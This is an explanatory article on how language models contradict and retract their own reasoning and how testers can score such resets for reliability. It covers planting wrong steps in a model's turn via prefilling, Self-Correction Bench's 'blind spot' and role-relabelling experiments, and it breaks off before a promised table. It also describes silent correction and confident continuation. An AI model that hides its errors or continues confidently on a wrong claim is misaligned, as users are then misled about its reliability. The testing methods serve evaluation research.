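# Whether resetting incorrect reasoning counts as reliability: how to test and score a language model's retraction of its own contradictions

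## What a contradiction, a reset and a retraction are

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use these models to answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. Many models now write pages of working before they answer. This working is called the *reasoning trace*, and the user may or may not see it. A *reasoning model* is a model trained to write a long trace before it answers.

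In a reasoning trace, a later line sometimes conflicts with an earlier one. The model may then write that the earlier line was wrong and go back to it. It may also use the right value from there on without mentioning the wrong one, or build on the wrong value and give the result without acknowledging the conflict. The everyday phrase "the model corrected itself" does not distinguish these outcomes, but anyone who wants to know whether such a correction makes a model more reliable has to do so first.

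### How a trace comes about

A model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. To produce the next token it takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token it knows; the software then picks one. That token joins the text, and the computation runs again. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which the probability of a whole output y, given a prompt x, is a product with one factor per token:

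P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁, x)

Each factor depends only on the tokens before it. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) points out that once the software has picked a token, the token becomes part of the input for everything that follows, and the model cannot revise it. If an ordinary language model writes "12 × 5 = 50", it cannot erase the mistake as a person with a pencil could. It can only add "no, that should be 60" further down, and the wrong line remains part of the input for every new token.

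Errors in a model's earlier text can make its later answers less accurate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment with *injected errors*, which are wrong steps that a tester places in the model's own earlier text. The model's accuracy a hundred turns in was lower when its history contained more injected errors. Making models larger did not remove the effect, at least among models that answer without a long reasoning trace. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect in seven models on a multiple-choice science test. When the models had seen wrong answers earlier in the conversation and then chose wrongly, more than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those answers. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

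*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for how errors could build up. Suppose each step has the same chance q of failing when all the steps before it are right, and earlier errors raise that chance in proportion to a constant c. The chance of failure at step t is then roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1). With illustrative values of 2% for q and 0.1 for c, the tenth step fails about 4.7% of the time. The paper presents the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

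A few systems can change text they have already written. *Diffusion* models fill in a whole block of text over several passes, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows one of them changing a tentative answer. The prompt asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning. The model's leading guess was 9, but it changed to the correct answer, 8, as the reasoning later in the block developed. *Reviser* (2026) describes models that write by moving a cursor and can delete text. Between 93% and 97% of the outputs from its self-correcting versions involved at least one deletion. The finished text doesn't show these deletions, so a tester would need the log of edits. Everything below concerns ordinary models, which can't delete their mistakes.

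### Where a contradiction can lie

A *contradiction* is a pair of claims that cannot both be true. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise definition, written as an instruction for a *judge model*, a language model that labels or grades the text of another. It calls two passages a hard contradiction if they concern the same object, quantity or conclusion under the same conditions, cannot both be true, and both still stand. The pair does not count if the model has withdrawn one of them or offered it only as an alternative. Hedging ("possibly late, though early cannot be ruled out") and answers that are merely wrong do not count either. The paper applies the test only to the text delivered to the user, but a tester could also apply it to a trace.

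Both claims may appear in the trace. In *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023) asked models about the sentence "The cleaner got mad at the farmer because she brought lots of dirt". One model wrote that the farmer had brought the dirt, then concluded two steps later that "she" was the cleaner.

One claim may be in the trace and the other in the answer. Wang and colleagues give their judge the example of a derivation that obtains x = 3, checks it by substitution, and then presents x = 5 as the result. Looser mismatches are harder to classify. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested how models infer the best explanation of a set of facts. In one murder puzzle, GPT-5.6-Luna's trace called Justin Tanner "a likely suspect", but its answer named Ed Puckett, against whom the trace had made no case. "Likely" leaves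 room for another suspect, so this mismatch does not meet the strict conditions, even though the answer does not follow from the trace.

A model can also give two answers that conflict, either to the same question asked twice or after a user has challenged it. Liu and colleagues point to earlier work on both: Mündler and colleagues showed in 2023 that models make incompatible claims about the same entity, and Laban and colleagues showed in 2024 that models often change an answer under a simple challenge. The information has to be the same both times. When Salimi and colleagues fed models the evidence on a cyberattack in batches and asked after each batch who was behind it, a new name could be a proper response to new facts. (It seldom came: in 78.5% of 400 runs the model named the same culprit throughout.)

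The fourth place is the question. A *flawed premise* is a statement in the question that is false or conflicts with the rest of it. One detective story in AbductionBench describes a suspect first as a janitor and later as the victim's financial advisor. Gemini-3.8-Flash wrote in its trace that it was trying to reconcile the two descriptions, but the user received only the number of the suspect it chose, because the instructions allowed nothing else.

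### The typology of 2023

Liu and colleagues made an early attempt to sort such failures. They gave models short sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, asked for an answer with reasons, and marked the answer and each reasoning step as right or wrong. They define three types of self-contradictory reasoning.

- **Type 1:** every step is right and the answer is wrong. A model explained correctly that a guard admired a writer's romantic novels, and then answered that "he", the one who was best at writing them, was the guard.
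- **Type 2:** at least one step is wrong and the answer is right. A model reasoned that "his" indicates a male person and that it "thus" meant the attendant, which happened to be so.
- **Type 3:** two steps contradict each other, as with the cleaner and the farmer.

Only Type 3 is a contradiction between steps. The other types depend on correctness, so a tester needs an answer key to find them, and many of those cases contain no incompatible claims. On one set of sentences that run against gender stereotypes, the annotators found 129 cases for GPT-3.5 and 163 for a smaller model, Mistral 7B. Type 3 made up under 1% of the GPT-3.5 cases and about 21% of the Mistral cases. By far the most common fault for GPT-3.5 was reasoning that assumed its own conclusion.

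The typology also has no category for retraction. A single wrong step makes the reasoning wrong, whatever comes after it. Read literally, the formula assigns Type 2 to a trace in which the model makes an error, admits it and reaches the right answer. If the model makes the same error, never corrects it and reaches a wrong answer, the trace falls outside all three types, because the wrong answer is consistent with the wrong reasoning. This may not matter much for explanations of two or three sentences, but for long traces it ranks the model that corrected itself below the one that didn't. *Beyond Correctness* fixes this by requiring that both claims still stand.

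### From the contradiction to the user

After a contradiction appears, the model can notice it, retract the wrong claim, correct that claim, and tell the user what happened. It can stop at any point in this sequence.

Suppose a model is asked how many pens a shop has if it has 12 boxes of 5 pens and 3 loose pens. The right answer is 63, but the model's trace begins: "12 × 5 = 50. With the 3 loose pens that makes 53. Check: 6 boxes hold 30 pens, and 12 boxes hold twice as many." Twice 30 is 60, so the check contradicts the opening claim that 12 × 5 = 50, even if the model never writes "60". The *provisional answer*, meaning the model's answer before any retraction, is 53.

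| What happens | What the model writes next | Retracted? | Repaired? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit retraction with repair | "Twice 30 is 60, so 50 was wrong. 60 + 3 = 63." | yes | yes | 63 |
| Silent correction | "60 + 3 = 63." | no | yes, without a word | 63 |
| Confident continuation | "So the shop has 53 pens." | no | no | 53 |
| Retraction without repair | "That does not fit. 12 × 5 = 50 was wrong." | yes | no | none, or still 53 |

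A *retraction* is an explicit statement that an earlier claim was wrong, whether or not a correct one follows. A *repair* replaces the wrong claim and everything that depended on it. A model that changes 50 to 60 but leaves the total calculated from it at 53 has made only part of the repair. *Silent correction* means using the right value later without saying that the earlier one was wrong. *Confident continuation* means building on a wrong claim or a flawed premise and giving the result without a warning. In a *false retraction*, the model withdraws a correct claim ("12 × 5 = 60. No, that should be 50"). A reader who does not check the multiplication cannot tell this from a valid retraction.

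We can tell that a model noticed its error only if it writes something about it. In the silent correction above, the model may have noticed that 50 was wrong, or it may have worked out 60 afresh without regard to the 50. Salimi and colleagues treat an unresolved contradiction and a correction as the same event, distinguished by whether the model noticed, which they judge by what it wrote. Their rule counts the silent correction as an unresolved contradiction, although the answer is right. A right answer is weak evidence of noticing in any case. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a test in which the experimenters altered one step of a model's reasoning and made it continue from there. The judge model found that the model fixed the injected error in 27% of the continuations without being prompted to check. But the paper also treats a right answer after such an alteration as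 a sign that the written reasoning had not determined the output, in which case there was nothing for the model to notice.

A model may not recover from a wrong draft even after explicitly judging it incorrect, and how well it recovers varies a good deal between models. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports how models did on an arithmetic puzzle when they were shown a wrong draft, counting only the runs in which the model itself declared the draft incorrect. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did with no draft. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than without the draft.

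In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) developed a training method that distinguishes retraction from repair. When a detector flagged a factual claim as doubtful, their model had to maintain, retract or correct it. A good retraction had to be specific. A good correction had to name the inaccuracy and supply a true replacement, and they graded the two separately because a model can succeed at one without succeeding at the other. A model that silently corrected a claim would fail their test for a correction, because it would have replaced the claim without naming the error.

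People disagree about the last link. Wang and colleagues count visible self-correction in the final answer as a fault because they think the working should stay hidden. That standard is fair for the first row of the table, where the user gets 63 and loses little by not seeing 53. But it would be a poor reason to say nothing in the bottom row, where there is no sound total and the user needs to know that. Stating plainly that the total is uncertain should meet both demands, since it reports the outcome without showing the working.

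### What a reset is, and what only looks like one

In a *reset*, the model abandons a line of reasoning and starts again from an earlier point. Most researchers call this backtracking. In the pens example, the model would return to the 12 boxes and count again. It can reset without retracting anything, for example by saying "Let me count again from the start." The bottom row of the table shows a retraction without a reset.

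In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) follow earlier theory and set the target for a reset at the latest point from which a solution is still possible. A model that steps back only one line may remain inside the faulty branch, and one that goes back too far throws away good work. Their software also deletes the abandoned branch from the text, which an ordinary model cannot do for itself. They warn that the model can then make the same mistake again, so they also tested a version that leaves a short note on what failed. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents, which are models that act through software tools. Deleting the failed step and retrying from a clean context led to the most repeats of the failed action and did not raise success. Although a wrong line left in the text can make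 later ones worse, it also seems to help the model avoid repeating the mistake.

A reset is neither good nor bad in itself. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 of one model's traces on competition mathematics. An early, isolated repair often accompanied a correct solution, while incorrect traces more often had serious reversals that persisted and clustered late.

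Several ordinary steps in reasoning can look like a reset. A model that considers whether the 3 loose pens might already be among the boxed ones, and concludes that they are extra, is weighing alternatives, because it never claimed that they were boxed. A model may also rule out an option on the evidence. In one item from Salimi and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B had to explain how a couple came to spend a relaxing evening after the wife's day off. It rejected the suggestion that they had no time to do anything, writing that this "contradicts" the first observation, but it had not contradicted itself. Salimi and colleagues call this ordinary elimination and count a reset only when the model is correcting its own mistake.

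Other papers use different definitions. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) requires the model to change a hypothesis it has already stated, and disregards contrast words such as "but" unless they mark a real correction. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) includes changing strategy and exploring another path, so a model that drops a slow method for a quick one would count as backtracking even if it had made no error. Labellers will report different numbers of resets for the same trace depending on which definition they use.

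Proof by contradiction is the case that a careless labeller is most likely to mistake for a reset, because it also contains a claim, a conflict and a rejection. A model might write: "Suppose the total were 53. Without the loose pens that leaves 50 in 12 boxes, a little over 4 in each. But each box holds 5, so the total is not 53." The model never asserted that the total was 53, but only supposed it in order to disprove it. The word "suppose" before the conflict distinguishes this from a retraction.

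## What a reset must show before it counts towards reliability

A transcript in which a model writes "50 was wrong" and goes on to answer 63 records only one run on one question, and the next run might end in 53. Evaluators have to decide what they mean by reliability, and how a reset could add to it, before they count the reset in the model's favour.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this definition does not yet carry over to AI agents because it requires a settled notion of failure, a known pattern of use and fixed operating conditions. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, its users can ask for almost anything, and the software around it keeps changing. Rabanser and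 colleagues therefore measure several properties that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries already ask for under various names.

### The dimensions of reliability

They divide reliability into four dimensions. *Consistency* means that the system behaves the same way when it repeats a task. *Robustness* means that it continues to perform well when conditions depart from normal. *Predictability* means that its stated confidence shows where it is likely to fail. *Safety* here means only that failures do limited harm. Twelve metrics cover the four dimensions, but none counts resets, so the last column of the table gives only the expected effect.

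| Dimension | What the metrics compare | Likely effect of resets |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, and cost across repeated runs | Steadier outcomes if the model catches its error every time; more varied paths and costs |
| Robustness | Accuracy with and without tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Better if the model catches the errors that these changes cause |
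| Predictability | Confidence against success rate (calibration), confidence on successes against failures (discrimination), and a score that combines both | Better if the model states less confidence where doubt remains |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule, and the harm done when a rule is broken | Better only if the reset comes before the harmful action |

These metrics deliberately leave out accuracy. If a model solves a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. A reset can therefore raise accuracy while lowering consistency. Suppose one version of a model always fails a task, and a new version catches and corrects the error in half its runs. Accuracy on the task rises from 0 to 50%, while consistency falls from 1 to 0. This helps a user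 who checks every answer, but a user who knew to keep the model away from such tasks can no longer predict how it will do on them.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer-service tasks and general research questions, repeating each task or question five times per model. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though the testers had them pick the most probable token wherever that setting was available, which removes the most obvious source of variation.

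*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a September 2026 review by Pan, Hong and Xie, keeps the four dimensions and adds two for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. *Governability* is whether people can audit and constrain the system over time. *Recoverability* is whether failures can be detected, stopped, reversed or contained, and its measures include time to detection, time to repair and rollback success rate. Resets seem to fit best under recoverability, but only when they correct a failure, and a wrong line in a trace isn't necessarily a failure.

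### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard terms. A *failure* occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error. Reliability is "continuity of correct service". Many errors never become failures because the system overwrites them or never uses them, so they don't reach the *service interface*, where the user receives the service.

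In the pens example, the line "12 × 5 = 50" is an error. The fault is whatever produced that line, whether in the model or in the random choice of tokens. If the user receives 53, the service has failed. If the model changes 50 to 60 and the user receives only 63, there was a fault and an error but no failure.

Most of the outcomes described so far have a counterpart in this vocabulary. An error is *latent* until a message or signal indicates it. Confident continuation leaves the error latent and ends in an *unsignalled failure*. A model that says it could not establish a total also fails, but it signals the failure, so the user knows to count the pens another way. False retraction resembles a *false alarm* but can be worse, because the model may then replace the right value with a wrong one.

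*Fault tolerance* means avoiding failures although faults are present, usually by detecting an error and recovering from it. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier report, describe three ways to clear an error:

- **Rollback** returns the system to a state that it saved earlier, called a checkpoint.
- **Rollforward** takes the system to a new state that is free of the detected error.
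- **Compensation** uses spare information in the faulty state to eliminate the error.

A reset is a true rollback only when outside software deletes the abandoned branch of reasoning, as in the system Beresnev and colleagues built. An ordinary model leaves the wrong line in place and adds a retraction, which is closer to an imperfect rollforward.

### Before and after delivery

If the model writes "50 was wrong" before the user has an answer, it has caught the error before it became a failure. Once the user has received 53, the failure has already happened, and the retraction is part of the recovery. Avižienis and colleagues call the return to correct service a *service restoration* and the time between the failure and that return an *outage*. In their earlier report, whether a system is dependable depends partly on how long its outages last, so a late retraction still has value, and the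 sooner it comes, the more valuable it is.

A case that Rabanser and colleagues recount shows how much the timing of a retraction can matter. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, the airline refused the refund because its policy ruled it out, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. He could have chosen differently if the chatbot had withdrawn its claim before he bought the ticket, but not if it had corrected itself a week later.

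A silent correction can also mislead the user if the model has already delivered the wrong answer. Suppose the model has told the user that there are 53 pens, and the user then asks what they cost at £2 each. The model silently uses 63 and answers £126. The new answer is right, but the user still believes that there are 53 pens, so the price doesn't match the count. The same silent correction would have done the user no harm if the model had made it before giving the count.

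So a tester has to decide where delivery happens before labelling anything. If a product shows the trace as the model writes it, a reader may act on a wrong value before the model withdraws it. If another program reads the output, that program is the user. For an agent, every action that changes something outside the system is a delivery, because admitting afterwards that it should not have deleted a database does not restore the database. Pan and colleagues therefore grade a reasoning failure by the consequences of the action it led to.

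Pan and colleagues define the reliability of reasoning as the probability that a system reaches its conclusions through traces that are sound, grounded in checked sources and adequately complete, and that do not contradict one another across repeated runs when the system claims certainty. This is stricter than the older taxonomy in one respect, because a correct answer after an invalid trace is still a reasoning failure. If two mistakes cancel out, the user gets the right total and there is no failure under the older taxonomy, but the faults remain and may not cancel next time. It would be harsh to also count a trace as a failure when it contains an error, its retraction and a full repair. The conclusion of such a trace rests only on claims that have not been retracted by the end, and it seems reasonable to judge soundness by those.

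### Arguments for and against counting resets

The argument for counting resets comes from fault tolerance. The first electronic computers had unreliable parts, so engineers duplicated components and compared the results, or used three and took a vote. An error caught inside the machine did not matter if the final results were correct. By the same reasoning, a model that makes a mistake, corrects it and answers 63 has done what its user needed.

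This argument supports giving credit for the failures that resets prevent rather than for each reset. Engineers rate a recovery mechanism by its *coverage*, the probability that it works given that an error has occurred. A model with better coverage can still fail more often if it makes more errors. Suppose model A makes an error in 10 of 100 traces and repairs 5 of them, while model B makes an error in 40 of 100 and repairs 32. Model B has better coverage (80% against 50%) and over six times as many successful resets, but it gives 8 wrong answers to model A's 5.

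It also matters how independent the check is of the reasoning it checks. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* quotes Dionysius Lardner, who in 1834 recommended giving the same calculation to "separate and independent computers", preferably working by different methods. A model that rereads its own trace is not independent of the model that wrote it. In the pens example, whatever produced 50 may also lead the model to accept 50 when it rereads. Using a different method partly solves this. The check in that example worked because the model doubled the contents of 6 boxes instead of multiplying 12 by 5 again.

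Each genuine reset proves that something went wrong. This is the simplest objection to counting resets towards reliability, and it matters when choosing between models A and B. But a trace without a reset may still contain an error that hasn't surfaced, so a tester who marks models down for resets will reward them for leaving their errors alone. The tester can avoid this by counting the errors that a model didn't correct as well as those it did.

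A more serious objection is that the model may not repair the same slip on the next run. Suppose a model makes a certain slip in half its runs and repairs it in four out of five of those. It then gives the right answer 90% of the time, because the slip goes unrepaired in only 10% of all runs. Each transcript with a repair looks like good evidence of reliability. But if the runs are independent, the probability of five correct answers in five runs is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For a 90% chance of five out of five, the model would have to be right in about 98% of single runs, which means repairing the slip about 96% of the time.

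Accuracy alone does not show whether a model gets the same questions right every time. Suppose two models both score 90% on a set of ten questions. One always solves the same nine and fails the tenth, while the other solves each question in 90% of its runs. If each question is run five times, the first model answers nine of the ten correctly every time, and the second about six. Over many runs, the first model's outcome consistency score is 1 and the second's is 0.64. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, the first kind of model is easier to use safely, because its owner can find the question it fails and guard against it.

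A rescue that happens in only some runs still deserves attention. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish *solid* faults, which a tester can trigger at will, from *intermittent* ones. Going back and trying again is an adequate response to many intermittent faults, but not to solid ones, which call for a separately designed method. Repeated runs can therefore show whether a fault is solid or intermittent, and whether resets catch it often enough.

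Resets also take time and money. Under the 2004 taxonomy, an answer that arrives too late is a failure even if its content is correct, so a long chain of resets can itself cause a failure. If there is a deadline, the tester can set a time limit in advance and count slower runs as failures. Otherwise, the tester should report the delay alongside the accuracy so that users can judge whether the extra correct answers are worth the wait.

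The last objection is that a reset may replace a right claim with a wrong one. This matters more when more of the model's claims are right to begin with. Suppose a model gives 100 provisional answers, 90 right and 10 wrong. It then replaces 8 of the wrong answers with right ones and 9 of the right answers with wrong ones. It has corrected 80% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 10% of its right ones, but its score has fallen from 90 to 89. At this ratio, if every withdrawal turns a wrong answer right or a right one wrong, the model must withdraw wrong answers at nine times the rate of right ones to break even. False retractions are therefore no reason to disregard resets, but each one must lower the score by as much as a correction raises it.

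### Four tests

These arguments lead to four conditions that resets should meet before they count towards a model's reliability.

Resets must improve the delivered answers. The test compares the provisional answer with the delivered one in the same run. Comparing runs with resets to runs without them could mislead, because a model may well reset more often on hard questions. Only the delivered answer earns credit here, so a retraction that doesn't correct the error earns none.

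**The model withdraws wrong claims far more often than right ones.** A model might retract half its answers, right or wrong, and do slightly better on the second attempt because it had more time. Its final answers would improve, but its retractions wouldn't indicate which claims were wrong. This requirement rules out such a model, but only if the test includes plenty of correct claims that it could wrongly withdraw. If the test contained only errors, a model that retracted everything would get a perfect score. How large the difference must be depends on the mix of right and wrong claims, as the example of the 100 answers shows.

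**The behaviour repeats across runs.** The model should catch the error in every run where it makes it, and its final answer should be correct in every run. A run without the error needs no reset. Rabanser and colleagues similarly let users leave consistency of path out of the overall score where varied approaches are useful. The tester should also reword the questions, because some models in that study coped well with broken tools but did worse when the same request was reworded. Each new version of the model needs a new test. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence from one configuration may no longer hold once the model, the prompt or the tools change.

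**The model discloses what remains doubtful.** It should report a total it can't settle or a delivered answer it later finds to be wrong, but it need not report a slip it fully corrected before answering. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or refers the case to a person. The warnings must also separate the answers more likely to be wrong from the rest. Rabanser and colleagues describe a code reviewer that gives about 70% confidence to every bug it reports. Even if 70% of the reports are correct, the figure does not help anyone decide which ones to check. In their experiments, recent models were better than earlier ones at estimating their overall success rate, but on the general research questions they were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures.

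How strictly the four conditions should apply depends on whether a person reviews the answer before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but still be unacceptable when it acts alone. The same goes for a model that catches most of its own errors. An error it misses takes a reviewer some time to check, but if nobody reviews the answer, the error becomes a failure as soon as the model delivers it.

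## Testing recovery from errors planted in the model's reasoning

Strong models make few mistakes on problems with known answers, and the mistakes differ from model to model. To test recovery without waiting for a mistake, a tester can write one into the model's reasoning. The tester can then give every model the same error and know exactly where it is.

### How to run the test

The tester needs software that allows *prefilling*, which means writing the first part of the model's turn and having the model continue as if it had written that part itself. Few companies allow this with their closed models, so nearly all the evidence below comes from open models, which anyone can download and run. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

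For the pens problem, a full test would go like this:

1. Ask the question several times without interfering. Keep the problem only if the model usually answers 63, so that a later failure points to the planted error.
2. Take a trace that the model wrote, cut it off at a chosen point and add "12 × 5 = 50". Check that the added step is wrong and that following it leads to a wrong answer.
3. Let the model continue, several times, without asking it to check anything.
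4. Ask the question in a new conversation, with "12 × 5 = 50" in the user's message.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a correct step, "12 × 5 = 60", to see whether the model withdraws it.

The tester records whether each final answer is right and, separately, whether the model labeled the planted step wrong, because a right answer alone is only weak evidence that the model detected the error. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 problems right with no planted error, 40 with an error planted in its own reasoning, and 80 with the same error in the user's message. Errors in its own reasoning reduced its score by 55 problems. It was evidently able to reject many of these errors, because it did so when they came from the user.

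The check in step 2 is easy to skip. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, used a language model to write the wrong steps for their tests. In their printed example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. In the supposedly wrong step, the new number equals 500 plus the original and also equals 12 less than nine times the original, and both statements are true. If many of the planted steps were like this one, the measured recovery rate would be too high.

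### Self-Correction Bench

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares errors in the model's own turn with identical errors in the user's message. The benchmark has three sets. The first has trivial questions with wrong answers, such as "1 + 1" answered with 3. For the second, GPT-4.1 put one mistake into each worked solution to a set of school word problems, and another model followed the faulty steps to confirm that they led to a wrong answer. The third uses real mistakes that language models made in harder mathematics. The table gives the average share of correct final answers across 14 non-reasoning models.

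| Set | Items | Error in the model's turn | The same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (SCLI5) | 286 | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Word problems (GSM8K-SC) | 1,313 | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics (PRM800K-SC) | 448 | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Tsui expresses the gap as a single figure, the *blind spot*:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

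The blind spot is 0 if the two accuracies are equal and 1 if the model corrects only the user's errors. On the word problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in the model's own turn, so its blind spot was 1 − 1.9/65.2, or about 97%. The average over the 14 models was 64.5%. Two closed models that allowed prefilling had somewhat smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

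A small blind spot doesn't mean that a model catches its errors. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, scored 48.9% and 49.1% in the two conditions on the harder mathematics, so its blind spot is close to zero even though it failed about half the problems in each. Testers should therefore publish both accuracies alongside the ratio. They should also report the accuracy from a run without any error, which the formula leaves out, to show how much the error lowered the score.

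Moving the error into the user's message changes its apparent author, but it also gives the model a fresh turn in which it can solve the problem from the beginning. Tsui acknowledges that this design cannot separate the effect of role from that of position in the conversation. In the set of trivial questions, the planted text is already a complete answer, so the model can stop there. In the printed example, the model ends its turn right after "The answer is 3."

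This may partly explain why adding a single word helps so much. When Tsui put "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. A model can hardly stop after "Wait", and it usually goes on to recheck what it just wrote. However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these results can't show whether "Wait" also leads models to withdraw correct answers. When von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after a correct step in logic problems, the share of problems solved changed by less than one percentage point, which suggests that it may not. But they tested only reasoning models, which may be less likely than other models to abandon a correct answer.

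Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and some did slightly better with the error in their own turn. Tsui attributes this to their training data. In five ordinary instruction datasets, the median example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces, nearly all of them non-mathematical, and its blind spot on the three test sets fell by 76.0%. On the word problems, accuracy with the error in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Accuracy with the error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also shrinks the measured blind spot, but only a little. This is good evidence that training on reasoning traces reduces the blind spot, but weaker evidence that the correction words are the cause, because reasoning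 traces differ from ordinary answers in other ways.

Tsui also compared two models' internal activations when an error was in the model's own turn and when the same error was in the user's message. The activations differed in a consistent direction. Shifting them towards the "user" state, without changing the text, raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. Adding "Wait" barely shifted the activations in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

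### The same claim under a different label

Chat software labels each piece of text with a role, such as user, assistant, tool or system. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how much this label matters when the claim stays the same. They planted a wrong claim in the model's thought, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and let the model continue for two turns. They kept only the problems on which it failed to correct the claim.

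The researchers then told the model to audit its reasoning and to identify and correct any wrong intermediate result. In the baseline condition, they added nothing else. In the other conditions, they first repeated the wrong claim, character for character, in a user message (with or without "Wait"), as the output of a calculator tool, or in a block labelled as the system's memory. The study therefore measures correction on request, which may be more common than unprompted correction.

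Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each. A judge model counted a correction only if the tested model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one label raised the correction rate by a statistically significant amount, and the largest increase in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine combinations remained significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. On generated logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B never named the error in the baseline but named it in 93.3% of cases when the claim came from the user. The two combinations without a significant effect had less room for improvement, because the models already named the error in 66.7% and 76.7% of baseline cases.

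The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B named the error in only 16.7% of baseline cases but gave the right final answer in 76.7%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 0% and 70.0%. Across eight comparisons, relabelling changed final accuracy by between −13 and +17 points, and none of the changes was significant. With the memory label, Llama-3.3-70B named the error in 86.7% of cases but solved four fewer of the 30 problems than in the baseline, a difference that chance could easily explain.

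The study is thus mainly about disclosure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that relabelling exposes errors but does not improve final answers. That is still useful to someone auditing a log, but a tester would be wrong to report the jump from 0% to 86.7% as a gain in reliability, since the user got no more right answers than before.

The baseline has a weakness too, because it contains the wrong claim only once, while every other condition repeats it just before the instruction to audit. The repetition may simply direct the model to the error. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation in two experiments, both using only Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic. In the first, they placed the second copy inside the model's own thought. The model named the error in 23.3% of cases, compared with 16.7% in the baseline and 70.0% with the memory label. Repetition alone therefore explains little of the effect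 in this model.

The second experiment varied the wrapping around the repeated claim. Square brackets gave 33.3%, the prefix "NOTE:" gave 36.7%, and a pair of neutral tags gave 40.0%. So 23 of the 53 points gained with the memory label came from setting the claim apart, without any role label. The memory label raised the rate from 40.0% to 70.0%, but it made two changes at once, putting the text in a system message and the word "memory" in its tag. When Chen and colleagues kept the system role but replaced "memory" with the nonsense word "xqzy", the rate was only 30.0%. For this model, the word seems to matter more than the role, although the paper attributes the effect to role labels.

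The gain from the memory label also varied with the wording of the instruction, from 6.7 to 53.3 points across five versions, and was largest with the wording used in the main experiment. The two controls were not run on the other 11 combinations, so it is hard to say how much of the effect there comes from the label. A replication could fix this by including the second copy in the baseline as well.

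Labels can affect the final answer under other conditions. In a separate test on arithmetic problems it had solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim in its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own thought, and at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true and not to verify it raised the rate for outside claims to 70%. How often a model adopts outside claims therefore depends on its instructions, so testers should keep the instructions the same in every condition.

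### How recovery varies with the model and the error

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning without asking it to check anything. They took the first 100 tokens of the model's solution, had a larger model alter a number, an operator or a phrase, and let the first model finish. They repeated the test with openings that another model had written, but still placed them in the tested model's turn, as if it had written them. The table shows the share of correct answers on school word problems.

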